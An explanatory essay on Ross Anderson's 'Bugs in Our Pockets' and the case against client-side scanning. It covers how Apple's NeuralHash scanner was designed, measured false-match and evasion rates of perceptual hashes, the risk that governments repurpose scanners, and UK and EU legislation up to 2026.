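# Ross Anderson, "Bugs in Our Pockets" and the case against client-side scanning

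## What is client-side scanning, and what did Apple propose?

Client-side scanning is software on a person's own phone or computer that searches their files or messages for forbidden content and can report what it finds. Many online services already search the images and videos their users upload for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They do this on their own computers, which is called server-side scanning. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020. End-to-end encryption prevents server-side scanning because only the sender's and receiver's devices can decrypt the messages. Some governments have therefore asked companies to search on the device instead, before a message is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

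Supporters of client-side scanning see it as a way to settle the long conflict over encryption. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Landau (2021) gives their reasoning before disputing it. They argue that the encryption remains intact, the search happens on the phone, and people with no abuse images have nothing to fear because no information about them leaves the device. Opponents reply that encryption protects very little once a program has read the message on someone else's behalf.

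### The two papers

In October 2021, fourteen security researchers argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that offenders can evade a scanner on the device, attackers can mislead it, and governments can turn it to other uses. They found no design that would help the police substantially without putting law-abiding people at risk. The paper first appeared on the preprint server arXiv, and a peer-reviewed version followed in the Journal of Cybersecurity (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024). In that version, all fourteen ask to be regarded as joint first authors. Their names are in alphabetical order, so Anderson's place near the top doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

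In 1997 several of the fourteen wrote against key escrow, under which a third party would hold copies of people's encryption keys, and in 2015 against "exceptional access", a requirement that companies keep some way for the authorities to get at encrypted data. Client-side scanning does not involve the keys, so the group treated it as a new problem that needed a new analysis. Schneier (2021), one of the group, says in *Security Risks of Client-Side Scanning* that they had been working on the paper well before Apple announced its own scanner in August 2021, and that their subject is the general idea. The paper examines Apple's design in detail, but a flaw found only in that design would not settle the argument about client-side scanning in general.

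Anderson wrote the second paper, *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022), alone. It responds to a July 2022 paper by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, who had asked whether the choice between child safety and private messaging has to be all-or-nothing. Anderson opposes two draft laws, the UK's Online Safety Bill and the EU's CSA Regulation, which was proposed in May 2022 and which opponents nicknamed "Chat Control". By late 2026, negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the EU proposal, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). As Anderson read the drafts, both covered the text of messages as well as known images, and software would search that text for signs of grooming (an adult's approach to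 a child with the aim of sexual abuse) and, under the British bill, terrorist recruitment.

Anderson worked on security engineering, the design of systems that must withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents. He held a chair in the subject at Cambridge from 2003 (Beresford 2024, the department's obituary) and divided his time between Cambridge and Edinburgh from 2021 (Schneier, *In Memoriam*, 2024). He also founded and chaired the Foundation for Information Policy Research (Royal Society profile). He died in March 2024.

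### Known images and new content

A scanner can recognise content in two ways, and much of the later argument turns on which of them a proposal relies on.

The older method uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image that stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes the image or saves it in another format. (With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole value.) The scanner computes each picture's fingerprint and looks for it on a list. Some systems, including Apple's NeuralHash, require an exact match between fingerprints, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA accepts fingerprints that are numerically close.

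Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, so companies get the list of fingerprints from a curator with legal protection to keep the images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK. The company receives only the fingerprints and never needs the pictures. The scanner can find exact or lightly altered copies of images that a curator has already catalogued, but it can't detect new images.

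A classifier is a machine-learning model trained to recognise a type of content, including items that nobody has catalogued. Its makers train it on examples of innocent material and of targeted material, which is whatever the scanner is set to find, illegal or not. The face detector that helps an iPhone camera focus is a harmless example. In 2021, Abelson and colleagues considered classifiers the best available way to filter video and usually the best way to filter text. By their account, most abuse material had been video for some years, and grooming happens in words. A list of fingerprints of known photographs therefore covers only a small part of the material the two draft laws were meant to address.

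Both methods need access to unencrypted content, and both sometimes produce false positives by flagging innocent content. A true match with a catalogued image points an investigator to a particular file that somebody has already examined, whereas a classifier gives an estimate about material that perhaps nobody has examined.

NeuralHash looks for copies of known pictures, though it uses a neural network to compute their fingerprints. *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) explains that the network turns a picture into a series of numbers, which the software then reduces to a short string of bits. The network was trained to give similar results for altered copies of one picture and different results for different pictures. It was never trained on abuse images and did not learn to recognise them. Apple (2021) insists in its *Security Threat Model Review* that NeuralHash "is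 not an ML classifier", and this is right in the sense that matters here, because the system could search only for pictures on the list. But NeuralHash still had the weaknesses of a learned function, and outsiders were forging matches within days of getting the code.

### From the curator to the police

Abelson and colleagues divide scanning into six steps, which are much the same wherever the search takes place. The table follows their account of a scanner that uses perceptual hashes.

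| Step | On the company's server | On the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company picks a hashing algorithm and gives it to the curator | The same |
| 2 | The curator returns a list of fingerprints | The same |
| 3 | Users send content to or through the server | The company builds the list into its software and installs it on users' devices with an ordinary update |
| 4 | The server scans everything that arrives; human reviewers may check suspect items | The device does the scanning; a second automated scan on the server, and possibly a human review, is likely to follow |
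| 5 | Confirmed matches may go to the police, depending on the material and local law | The same |
| 6 | The curator updates the list from time to time | The same, and the company pushes each new list out to every device |

When the system uses a classifier instead of a list, the company chooses the model type and training method in step 1, the curator trains the model on its own material in step 2, and the scanner applies the model in step 4.

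Only steps 3, 4 and 6 change, but this alters who holds the algorithm and the list. A company that scans on its servers can keep both secret and use as much computing power as it will pay for. It can also compare millions of accounts at once, which is how spam filters notice that many people have received the same message. A scanner on a phone has none of these advantages. At least part of the algorithm, along with the list or model in some form, sits on a device that belongs to the person being searched, where anyone with the skill can extract and study it.

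Scanning on the device can also reach more data than scanning on a server, which is limited to what users have chosen to upload or send. Software on the device could in principle examine everything stored there, including notes the owner never meant to show anybody. How much it examines depends on how its makers set it up, and Apple's engineers worked hard to limit what theirs would examine.

### One photograph in Apple's system

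On 5 August 2021 Apple announced three child-safety features together, and people confused them from the start, as New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) points out. One gave users of Siri and the phone's search function advice on reporting abuse and warned off those who searched for CSAM. Another detected nudity in children's messages. The third, which provoked most of the dispute, scanned for CSAM. Apple postponed the scanner within weeks and never launched it.

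The nudity detector worked only on child accounts within a family group, and only if a parent turned it on. A classifier on the phone checked pictures in the Messages app, and the phone warned the child before a sexually explicit one was viewed or sent. If the child was under 13 and the parent had asked for notifications, the phone notified the parent once the child had clicked through two warnings. The phone reported nothing to Apple or the police. This was client-side scanning with a classifier, so it could flag pictures that nobody had catalogued.

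The CSAM scanner, which Apple planned to launch first in the United States, worked quite differently. It covered only pictures being uploaded to iCloud Photos, the service that copies an iPhone's picture library to Apple's servers. Users could avoid the scanner by turning the service off, and their phones would then compute no fingerprints of their pictures and make no comparisons. The scanner did not search messages for CSAM, although governments had mostly been complaining about encrypted messages.

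If iCloud Photos was on, the phone would compute each picture's NeuralHash just before upload and compare it with a list of hashes stored in the operating system. Apple could not check the images behind the list because it had no right to hold them, and it assumed in its threat model that a wrong image might get in, either through a curator's mistake or because someone had coerced the curator. Apple would therefore keep only hashes supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so it would discard any that came from American organisations alone. Every user would receive the same list with the same operating system, and Apple would publish a checksum so that anyone could confirm that their phone had that list.

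The phone cannot read the list, because Apple scrambles each fingerprint with a value that only Apple holds before sending the list out. The phone also cannot tell whether the picture has matched. It makes the comparison using private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. It then encrypts the result in what Apple calls a safety voucher, which also contains the picture's fingerprint and a small, low-resolution copy. The phone uploads the voucher to Apple's servers with the photograph.

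Pinkas (2021) explains in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, which Apple published, that two layers of encryption protect the voucher. Apple's server can open the outer layer only if the picture matched the list. Inside are the contents, still encrypted, and one share of the key to them. That key is the same for all of one user's vouchers, and the phone splits it so that a set number of shares can rebuild it but any smaller number reveals nothing. The usual method hides the key in a curve and makes each share a point on it. One point isn't enough to determine a straight line but two are, and a more complicated curve can require thirty. Apple planned to start with a threshold of thirty matches.

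Below the threshold, Apple cannot use the vouchers to view any of the pictures, including those that matched. It also cannot count the matches, because the phone occasionally sends dummy vouchers that the server cannot distinguish from real matches until the real matches pass the threshold.

Apple chose the threshold of thirty matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It had run NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, a margin it describes as two orders of magnitude, though the real ratio is about 33. At that rate, a library of a million photographs would produce one false match on average, and the chance of thirty would be smaller than one in 10<sup>32</sup> if the errors are independent of one another. The result depends heavily on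 that assumption. The calculation also covers only accidental matches, not the case where somebody doctors thirty innocent pictures so that they match. Pinkas gives a separate assurance that the cryptography will almost never mistake a fingerprint that is off the list for one that is on it. Whether two unlike pictures can share a fingerprint depends on NeuralHash, not on the cryptography.

Apple planned two further checks for that case. Once an account passed the threshold, the server could open only the matching pictures' vouchers. It would then run a second, independent perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies. Apple meant to keep this hash secret on its own servers, so that a forger who had studied NeuralHash on a phone could not test images against it. Pictures that matched again would go to human reviewers at Apple, who would judge whether they were CSAM. If they were, the reviewers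 would disable the account and send a report to NCMEC, which works with the police. If they were not, the account would stay open and the case would go to Apple's engineers.

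## Can the scanner be trusted to find the right content?

A scanner can flag innocent content or miss targeted content, either by chance or because someone arranged it. Engineers can measure the rate of chance errors and allow for it, but an attacker can produce as many errors as they like. Apple's threshold of thirty matches is a strong defence against chance false matches, but a much weaker one against someone who can make thirty matching pictures, and it does nothing to stop someone who alters pictures so that none match.

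### Accidental matches

In August 2021, the day after news broke that outsiders had extracted NeuralHash, Brad Dwyer of the computer-vision company Roboflow published a search for accidental matches, *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (2021). Dwyer computed fingerprints for all 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Apart from exact copies of the same file, 595 pairs matched. Nearly all were versions of the same picture, resized, cropped or watermarked, which NeuralHash is supposed to catch. Two pairs showed unrelated things, a nail matched with a ski and a hatchet matched with a nematode worm.

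ImageNet contains about a trillion distinct pairs of pictures, so this is roughly two false matches per trillion comparisons. (Dwyer's figure of two trillion counts each pair twice.) A scanner compares every photograph with every fingerprint on its list, so the risk per photograph grows with the length of the list. Dwyer could find no figure for the length of Apple's list. If it held half a million fingerprints, the ImageNet rate would give one false match per million photographs, which is Apple's worst-case assumption. Dwyer judged the result roughly in line with Apple's own test, and two matches are too few to support a more precise conclusion.

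At that rate, the threshold makes an accidental accusation extraordinarily unlikely. Suppose somebody has 100,000 photographs and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any particular number of them, and almost all the chance of thirty or more comes from exactly thirty:

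P(30 or more) ≈ e<sup>−0.1</sup> × 0.1<sup>30</sup> ÷ 30! ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−63</sup>

Apple was aiming only for a chance of less than one in a trillion, or 10<sup>−12</sup>. For this library, the false-match rate could be more than fifty times Apple's worst case and the chance would still be within that target. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, which are closer to what the scanner was looking for, and found no false matches. A sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of six in a million, but even at that rate the threshold would keep the chance within the target.

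The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent. Similar pictures tend to share a fingerprint, so if one frame in a burst of near-identical photographs matches by accident, the others probably will too. If thirty frames all share a fingerprint and the system counts each one, the chance of thirty false matches is the same as the chance of one. That chance is one in a million, which is a million times Apple's target.

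Errors can also be more common with some types of picture. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that Apple had revealed almost nothing about its test photographs and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike. Five years later, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that it treated them differently. They ran NeuralHash on two sets of unaltered pictures, 202,599 of celebrities' faces and the same number without people. The faces produced twelve false matches and the other set produced none.

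The fingerprints suggest why. A NeuralHash fingerprint has 96 bits, and across many pictures each bit should be 1 about half the time. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and many bits were correlated with one another. Fingerprints of faces therefore cluster in a small part of the possible range. Abusers sometimes blur faces to hide who is in a picture. Blurring made the clustering worse, and heavily blurred faces produced 270 false matches.

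The paper's headline error rates give the share of images that match any other image in the same collection, so they rise as the collection grows, reaching an estimated 5% for 100 million faces. A scanner compares photographs with a fixed list, so the error rate per comparison is more relevant. Twelve matches among about 20 billion pairs of faces is six per ten billion comparisons, around 300 times the ImageNet rate. At the rate for faces, checking a library of 50,000 portraits against a list of a million similar portraits would produce about thirty false matches, enough to cross Apple's threshold.

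That is probably too pessimistic for a real phone. Apple tested its system with fingerprints from NCMEC's actual collection and found only three false matches. This is hard to reconcile with the celebrity result unless few of the photographs, or few of the listed images, resembled posed portraits. Outsiders cannot check whether that was the case. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse images to help with a test, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper. Apple did reproduce all their results.

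They found a similar weakness in PhotoDNA, which many companies already run on their servers. One of PhotoDNA's creators estimated that it wrongly flags at most one image in 50 billion, but he did not explain how he reached that figure, which the European Commission has repeated. Testing the same faces, the researchers found one false match in 20 billion comparisons at a strict setting and 32 at a slightly looser one. The strict result is not far from the estimate if the estimate counts comparisons. If it counts images, each checked against a long list, the estimate is far too low.

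Both systems also often failed to match pictures that the researchers considered the same. NeuralHash gave them different fingerprints in 65% of cases, and PhotoDNA missed 24% at the strict setting and 18% at the looser one. These percentages may overstate the problem, because some of the supposed duplicates were separate shots of a person in almost the same pose, which a scanner for known images arguably doesn't need to match.

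### Errors that somebody causes

A company that scans on its own servers can notice and cut off somebody who submits thousands of test images. If the scanner is on the attacker's own phone, the attacker can keep trying images until one gets the desired result, and nobody sees the failed attempts. A successful attack works on everyone else's phone too, because all the phones run the same scanner.

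Abelson and colleagues describe several ways to exploit a scanner. An attacker can evade it by altering targeted content so that the scanner doesn't detect it. An attacker can also cause false alarms by making innocent content that the scanner flags, either to swamp the reviewers or to get a particular person reported. People already harass journalists by sending them abuse images and then reporting the journalists to the police. A picture that looks harmless but sets off the scanner would be easier to plant.

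The other two attacks happen before the scanner reaches anyone's phone. Poisoning means corrupting the examples or the list used to build the scanner. Spammers try this when they send spam to their own accounts and click "not spam", hoping the filter will learn to let it through. Backdooring means hiding a function in a machine-learning model during training. For example, a model might report any photograph of a particular person as a known abuse image. Both attacks can also affect server-side scanning, and a government could use them to search for people it dislikes.

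Outsiders took barely two weeks to extract an early version of NeuralHash that was already in iOS 14. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people made several innocent pictures that matched chosen fingerprints.

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye measured evasion on a larger scale. They tested five publicly available perceptual hashes, including Facebook's PDQ but not NeuralHash. For each hash, they built a list of 100,000 ImageNet pictures and tried to alter 1,000 of them so that they no longer matched but still showed the same thing. They repeated the experiment ten times and succeeded with more than 99.9% of the pictures, usually with changes that were hard to see. They needed only the fingerprint the hash gave, not knowledge of how it worked internally.

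A curator could add the altered versions to the list, but the researchers showed that one picture can be altered in many ways that produce widely different fingerprints, so the list would never include them all.

### The cost of a looser match

The obvious defence against altered pictures is to count less similar fingerprints as matches. An offender then has to change a picture more to escape detection, but the scanner also flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent images three of the hashes would flag each day on WhatsApp alone, assuming a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion shared images.

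| Perceptual hash | Strict match | Looser match | Loosest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |

Even the strict settings would send a million or more private pictures a day to someone to check, and the evasion attack still worked at the loosest settings. Lengthening the list from 100,000 pictures to 500,000 made PDQ's strict setting flag roughly five times as many innocent images. The researchers had removed pictures of faces from their data for privacy reasons, so the true numbers could be higher, given what the 2026 study found about faces.

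Apple's design used a different hash and acted only after thirty matches, so these figures do not apply directly to it. The researchers also modeled whether a threshold of that kind would solve the problem. In the model, everyone sends 1,000 images. Innocent users send nothing illegal, and offenders send 100 altered illegal images. The scanner was about as likely to flag an altered illegal image as an innocent one, so counting matches could not separate the two groups. The researchers call this a simple model and leave a fuller analysis for later work.

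### Apple's defences

In 2021 outsiders attacked a pre-release version of NeuralHash, which Apple never intended to be the only check. Apple's secret second hash and human reviewers are good defences against false alarms. Dwyer thought it unclear how hard it would be to make one picture that falsely matched on both hashes and also looked genuine to a reviewer. But to clear somebody's private photographs, a stranger still has to look at them.

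The second hash and the human reviewer don't help against evasion. If an altered abuse image fails to match on the phone, Apple's server can't open its voucher, so the image never reaches either check. Adding more hashes to the first check might help a little, but Abelson and colleagues cite research in which alterations that defeated one perceptual hash often defeated others.

Later versions of the software do not seem to have solved the problem either. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested a copy of NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and a newer version that has been on Macs since early 2024, and the two produced false matches at very similar rates. They did not test deliberate attacks, but they conclude from other recent research that attackers with the code can still easily produce both kinds of error. They consider designing a hash that withstands such attackers a much harder open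 problem than designing one that avoids accidental matches. Longer fingerprints might reduce the errors but would reveal more about the pictures.

### Offenders who take no precautions

A scanner that experts can defeat may still catch many people, because most offenders are not experts and some make no effort to hide. Companies still find known images by matching them on their servers. Facebook's 20 million suspected cases in 2020 suggest that many people share this material without even simple precautions. The 99.9% success rate therefore does not mean that 99.9% of offenders would escape.

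Abelson and colleagues reply that avoiding the scanner takes no technical skill if it is part of one app, because people can switch to another, say from WhatsApp to Signal. Most people stay where their friends are, but motivated groups can and will move. The app would then go on searching the messages of people who had nothing to hide after the people it was meant to catch had left.

There is some evidence that offenders choose their apps this way. IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* cites a survey of more than 30,000 active online offenders by the Finnish charity Protect Children. Many said they chose encrypted apps because they thought the risk of exposure or prosecution was lower. The IWF uses this to argue for blocking known images before upload on encrypted services, and the survey does show that such services attract offenders. But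 people who picked an app to avoid detection could pick another one for the same reason. Moving would be harder if a law covered every app or if the scanner were in the operating system, though Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner there could reach everything on the device.

Nobody knows how many offenders would move and how many would carry on carelessly. The number of reports can't settle this, because it leaves out offenders who escape detection. Abelson and colleagues also complain that nobody publishes proper statistics on how many reports lead to investigations, prosecutions or convictions. I don't offer an estimate, because any number would favour one side more than the evidence does.

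### Five British prototypes

The British government paid developers to show that scanning could work alongside end-to-end encryption. Its announcement, *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse*, named five winners of a £555,000 competition, the Safety Tech Challenge Fund. REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, evaluated their prototypes and published its report in February 2023. REPHRAIN believed this was the first independent public evaluation of its kind.

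The evaluators first published draft criteria and asked researchers, companies, police and children's charities to comment. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*, by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, lists the nine final criteria. These cover security, human rights, fairness, and performance under realistic conditions, including attempts to avoid detection. They also cover whether outsiders can audit a tool and whether users can challenge its decisions.

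The evaluators then had to apply the criteria without seeing any code or running any tests, so they could not measure any error rates. They relied on project descriptions, fortnightly progress reports and meetings with the developers. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University who had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant, reviewed the evaluation in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023). According to Boiten, the evaluators said these limits prevented them from judging the tools' effectiveness, robustness, performance or ability to work at scale.

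They could still see that the developers had generally made no plans for large numbers of false positives, and that users had no way to appeal against a wrong decision. None of the projects could claim to detect new abuse images reliably. One matched images against the IWF's list of known material. Others had no lawful access to abuse images and used substitutes, such as adult pornography, or nudity combined with an estimate of age from the face. Boiten expected this combination to produce many false positives and to miss abuse images in which no face is visible.

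Anderson discussed the report in *Bugs still considered harmful*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. He objected that the tool using the IWF's list had inadequate controls against false positives and malicious accusations, and that another relied entirely on human moderators to correct its mistakes. He thought that none of the five tools came close to meeting reasonable requirements for effectiveness and privacy, and that the project provided empirical support for the argument in *Bugs in Our Pockets*.

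That goes further than the evaluation supports. The tools were early prototypes built in five months, and Peersman and colleagues say explicitly that they were neither endorsing nor condemning them. The report is good evidence that the developers had not shown their tools to be accurate or safe, but it cannot show that better ones are impossible. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) recommends REPHRAIN's framework for judging future proposals, but concludes that governments should reject client-side scanning altogether. REPHRAIN itself made a narrower request in July 2023, when it called on Parliament to consider independent scientific evaluation before voting on the Online Safety Bill.

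## Could the scanner be turned to other uses?

Even a scanner that made no mistakes would search for whatever its operators set it to find. Abelson and colleagues therefore ask who could change its instructions, and divide the possible abusers into three groups.

A government that wanted to identify dissidents could use its legal authority to order the company or the curator to add pictures of protest leaders to the list. The EU, the UK and Australia already have laws that let them order technology companies to retarget existing scanning systems. Australian police have raided journalists for publishing images of war crimes.

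Some of those who might turn the scanner to other uses would have no authority to do so, such as a bribed employee, a corrupt police officer or a hacker working for a foreign state. The curator would be an obvious target, because anyone who controls the curator's list controls what every phone searches for. Intelligence services have run operations of this kind before. For decades the American and German services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that supplied cryptographic equipment to non-aligned countries, which gave NATO countries privileged access to much of the world's diplomatic and military traffic.

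The remaining group is people close to the phone's owner. If a scanner alerts someone else when it detects nudity, a controlling man could learn that his partner is sending intimate pictures to another person, and parents could learn that their child is gay before the child has told them.

### Green Dam

"Bugs in Our Pockets" cites as a precedent Green Dam, a Windows program it describes as the first client-side scanner deployed at scale. In May 2009 the Chinese government told computer makers to install it on every new PC sold from 1 July, officially to protect children from pornography and other harmful content. *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) found that its word lists contained obscenities and also political phrases, including references to the banned religious movement Falun Gong. When someone typed a listed phrase, the program closed the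 application they were using.

Green Dam also made computers less secure. In less than 12 hours of testing, the researchers found that any website a user visited could take control of the PC, and that a malicious update to the lists could do the same. The developers patched the first hole within days, but the researchers then found another in just over an hour.

Updates could change what Green Dam blocked without notifying the computer's owner. The OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* reports that testers installed one update and found that the pornography filters had stopped working, while the political and religious blocking remained. The testers thought this was probably a mistake.

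Abelson and colleagues write that China mandated Green Dam on all PCs sold from 2009 and that the software reported forbidden keywords to the authorities. Both claims need qualifying. The responsible ministry postponed the requirement on 30 June, one day before the deadline, according to *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*, a report by the CECC, a US congressional commission. In August the minister said the program would be compulsory in schools and internet cafés but not on individual PCs, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *China scales back censorship plans* (2009).

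Wolchok and colleagues describe an optional feature that reports to the authorities, but other testers never saw it do so. Li, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*, monitored the program's network traffic for four 24-hour periods and found no covert transmissions. They found two unexplained internet addresses in the code, one close to the message "Report successful". The program also kept records on the PC, including a screenshot every three minutes.

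Green Dam is good evidence that a government can put political targets into a program it presents as child protection. It is weaker evidence that a scanner's scope expands over time, because the first version the researchers examined already contained the political terms.

### What keeps the search narrow

"Bugs in Our Pockets" argues mainly that the scanner could be turned to other uses because it runs on the phone itself. Encryption cannot hide anything from software with full access to the phone, so only the scanner's settings limit the search, such as which list it uses, which folders it opens and how many matches trigger a report. Its makers can change all of these with an ordinary software update.

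"Bugs in Our Pockets" concludes that only policy prevents a scanner for illegal images from searching for other things that interest governments, and that the scanner would need only an update to search text, video and speech. In Apple's case, a small change could lower the threshold of thirty matches or extend the search to photographs that the owner never uploads.

French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, a messaging app used by drug dealers, and sent out a doctored update that made users' messages easy to intercept.

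It is easier to make a company change a system it already runs than to make it build one. Apple controls the iPhone's software, so a government willing to order new scanning targets could also order Apple to write a scanner from scratch. But when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone in 2016, Apple objected that it would have to create software that did not exist. Apple could not make that objection if it already ran a scanner and a government ordered it to add targets to the list.

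An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, so the police have to choose whom to listen to. But once every phone has a scanner, searching for one more thing costs very little.

"Bugs in Our Pockets" calls client-side scanning bulk interception, "albeit automated and distributed", even if almost nothing leaves most people's phones, because in its view the intrusion begins with the search. The police need a warrant to tap a suspect's phone, but the scanner examines everyone's content without a warrant or any suspicion. The paper therefore argues that countries that prohibit bulk interception must also prohibit bulk client-side scanning.

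People whose photographs match nothing could reply that nobody has learned anything about them. That is a real difference from a system that copies everyone's messages to a government computer, and I think the term "bulk interception" obscures it. But the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), a text on voluntary scanning by messaging services, describes the practice as an interference with the privacy of all users. Such interference can be lawful in the EU if it is necessary and proportionate. Abelson and colleagues say that nobody can reasonably claim client-side scanning meets that test.

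### Apple's two-country rule

Apple's rule that every fingerprint must come from organisations under two different governments would be a good defence against one corrupt curator or one government pressuring its own curator.

Apple's requirement that an image appear on lists from two jurisdictions would be less effective against governments that cooperate. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted lists. Apple could refuse them, but users would then depend on its judgement about which governments are independent of each other. Apple might also find it harder to refuse two close allies with better reputations.

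A government could also pressure Apple itself. Apple has moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a Chinese state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Neither case involved secretly changing what phones search for. Apple also intended to use a single list worldwide, so it could not have added a target for one country without adding it everywhere. But the single list and the two-country rule were both Apple's own policies, and it could have changed them under similar pressure.

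Another attack would need no help from a government or Apple. An attacker could alter a real abuse image until its fingerprint matched that of an innocent picture, such as a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. If curators in two countries catalogued the altered image in good faith, it would pass Apple's rule, and phones would then flag the Tiananmen photograph too. Apple's human reviewers should notice that the photograph shows no abuse, so the attack would get people reported only if someone had also corrupted or removed that check.

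### Checking a secret list

Outsiders could settle many of these doubts if they could see what the scanner was looking for, but publishing abuse images is illegal, and even publishing their fingerprints can be risky. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz showing that a PhotoDNA fingerprint can be turned back into a 26-by-26-pixel grey thumbnail that is sometimes clear enough to identify a person. NeuralHash fingerprints are shorter and appear much less vulnerable. Classifiers pose a similar problem, because attackers can extract sensitive training examples from a model, which could expose victims again if the model was trained on abuse images.

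The list of targets therefore has to stay secret, so outsiders cannot check it. The checksum that Apple promised to publish would have shown that everyone had the same list, but not what was on it. The list would also be hard to keep secret on the many Android phones that no longer receive security updates. If only well-protected phones ran the scanner, people with something to hide would have a reason to buy less secure ones.

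Abelson and colleagues say that a scanner's operators would have to let knowledgeable outsiders examine the targets, and that governments would have to protect these auditors from prosecution, as many already protect curators. This would help, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors, and the auditors would have to check again whenever the list of targets changed.

Cryptography offers a better answer than trust alone. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer designed proofs that let the public check certain facts about a scanner's list without seeing it. One proves that particular outside groups have approved the list. With another, a company could show that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on it. They also designed a way for users to learn eventually if the scanner had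 wrongly flagged their content.

These proofs would make it much harder for Apple to break its two-country rule unnoticed. They would show that two groups approved a list, but not that the groups checked it carefully or were free from government pressure. Both groups might also have approved the doctored abuse image described above. The second kind of proof could expose that trick, but only if someone asked about the right photograph. Neither kind would work for a classifier, which has no list. The three researchers themselves say that technology alone cannot fully resolve the problem of trust.

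Someone could also hide a target in the fingerprinting algorithm. In a 2023 paper, Jain, Creţu, de Montjoye and Antoine Cully built a hash that detected copies of known images normally but also recognised one chosen person's face 67% of the time. Adding a single image to the list activated this hidden function. A proof of who approved the list would not reveal the hidden function.

### Apple and the UK after 2021

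Apple paused its plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It explained why in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted Apple to detect abuse images in iCloud. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's privately stored iCloud data would give data thieves new opportunities. It added that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search other encrypted messaging systems.

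These are close to the objections critics had raised in 2021. Apple's change of mind carries some weight, since few companies had studied the problem as thoroughly. But Apple was giving its opinion of what might happen. It never launched the scanner, so nobody knows which new targets governments would have asked for.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The Act does not exempt encrypted services. The government told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom would use this power only where the technology was feasible. Ofcom began consulting on minimum accuracy standards in December 2024.

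### The EU's proposal

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 was much broader than Apple's plan. It covered new images and grooming as well as known images, and it included encrypted messages. This supports the prediction that governments would want more than a search for known photographs, but it is not a case of an existing scanner being given new targets. Abelson and colleagues write that the EU had been pushing for client-side scanning since July 2020, to combat terrorism as well as child abuse. The Commission also published its plan as a draft that the European Parliament and the member states could change.

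Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. It allowed scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 26 November 2025. That position dropped the explicit obligation to scan private messages, according to a campaign site's report, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*. Opponents said it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

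Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo have scanned messages voluntarily in the EU under a temporary exemption from its rules on confidential communications. The EU introduced the exemption in 2021 and extended it in 2024, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it again, to April 2028. Parliament wanted a shorter extension, and wanted companies to look for grooming and new images only in targeted cases, after a concrete report. On 26 March 2026 it rejected the extension altogether by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

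Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that she stressed the importance of material detected by platforms to criminal investigations. Parliament acknowledges in its July 2026 text that voluntary detection helps to identify and rescue victims and reduce the spread of abuse material.

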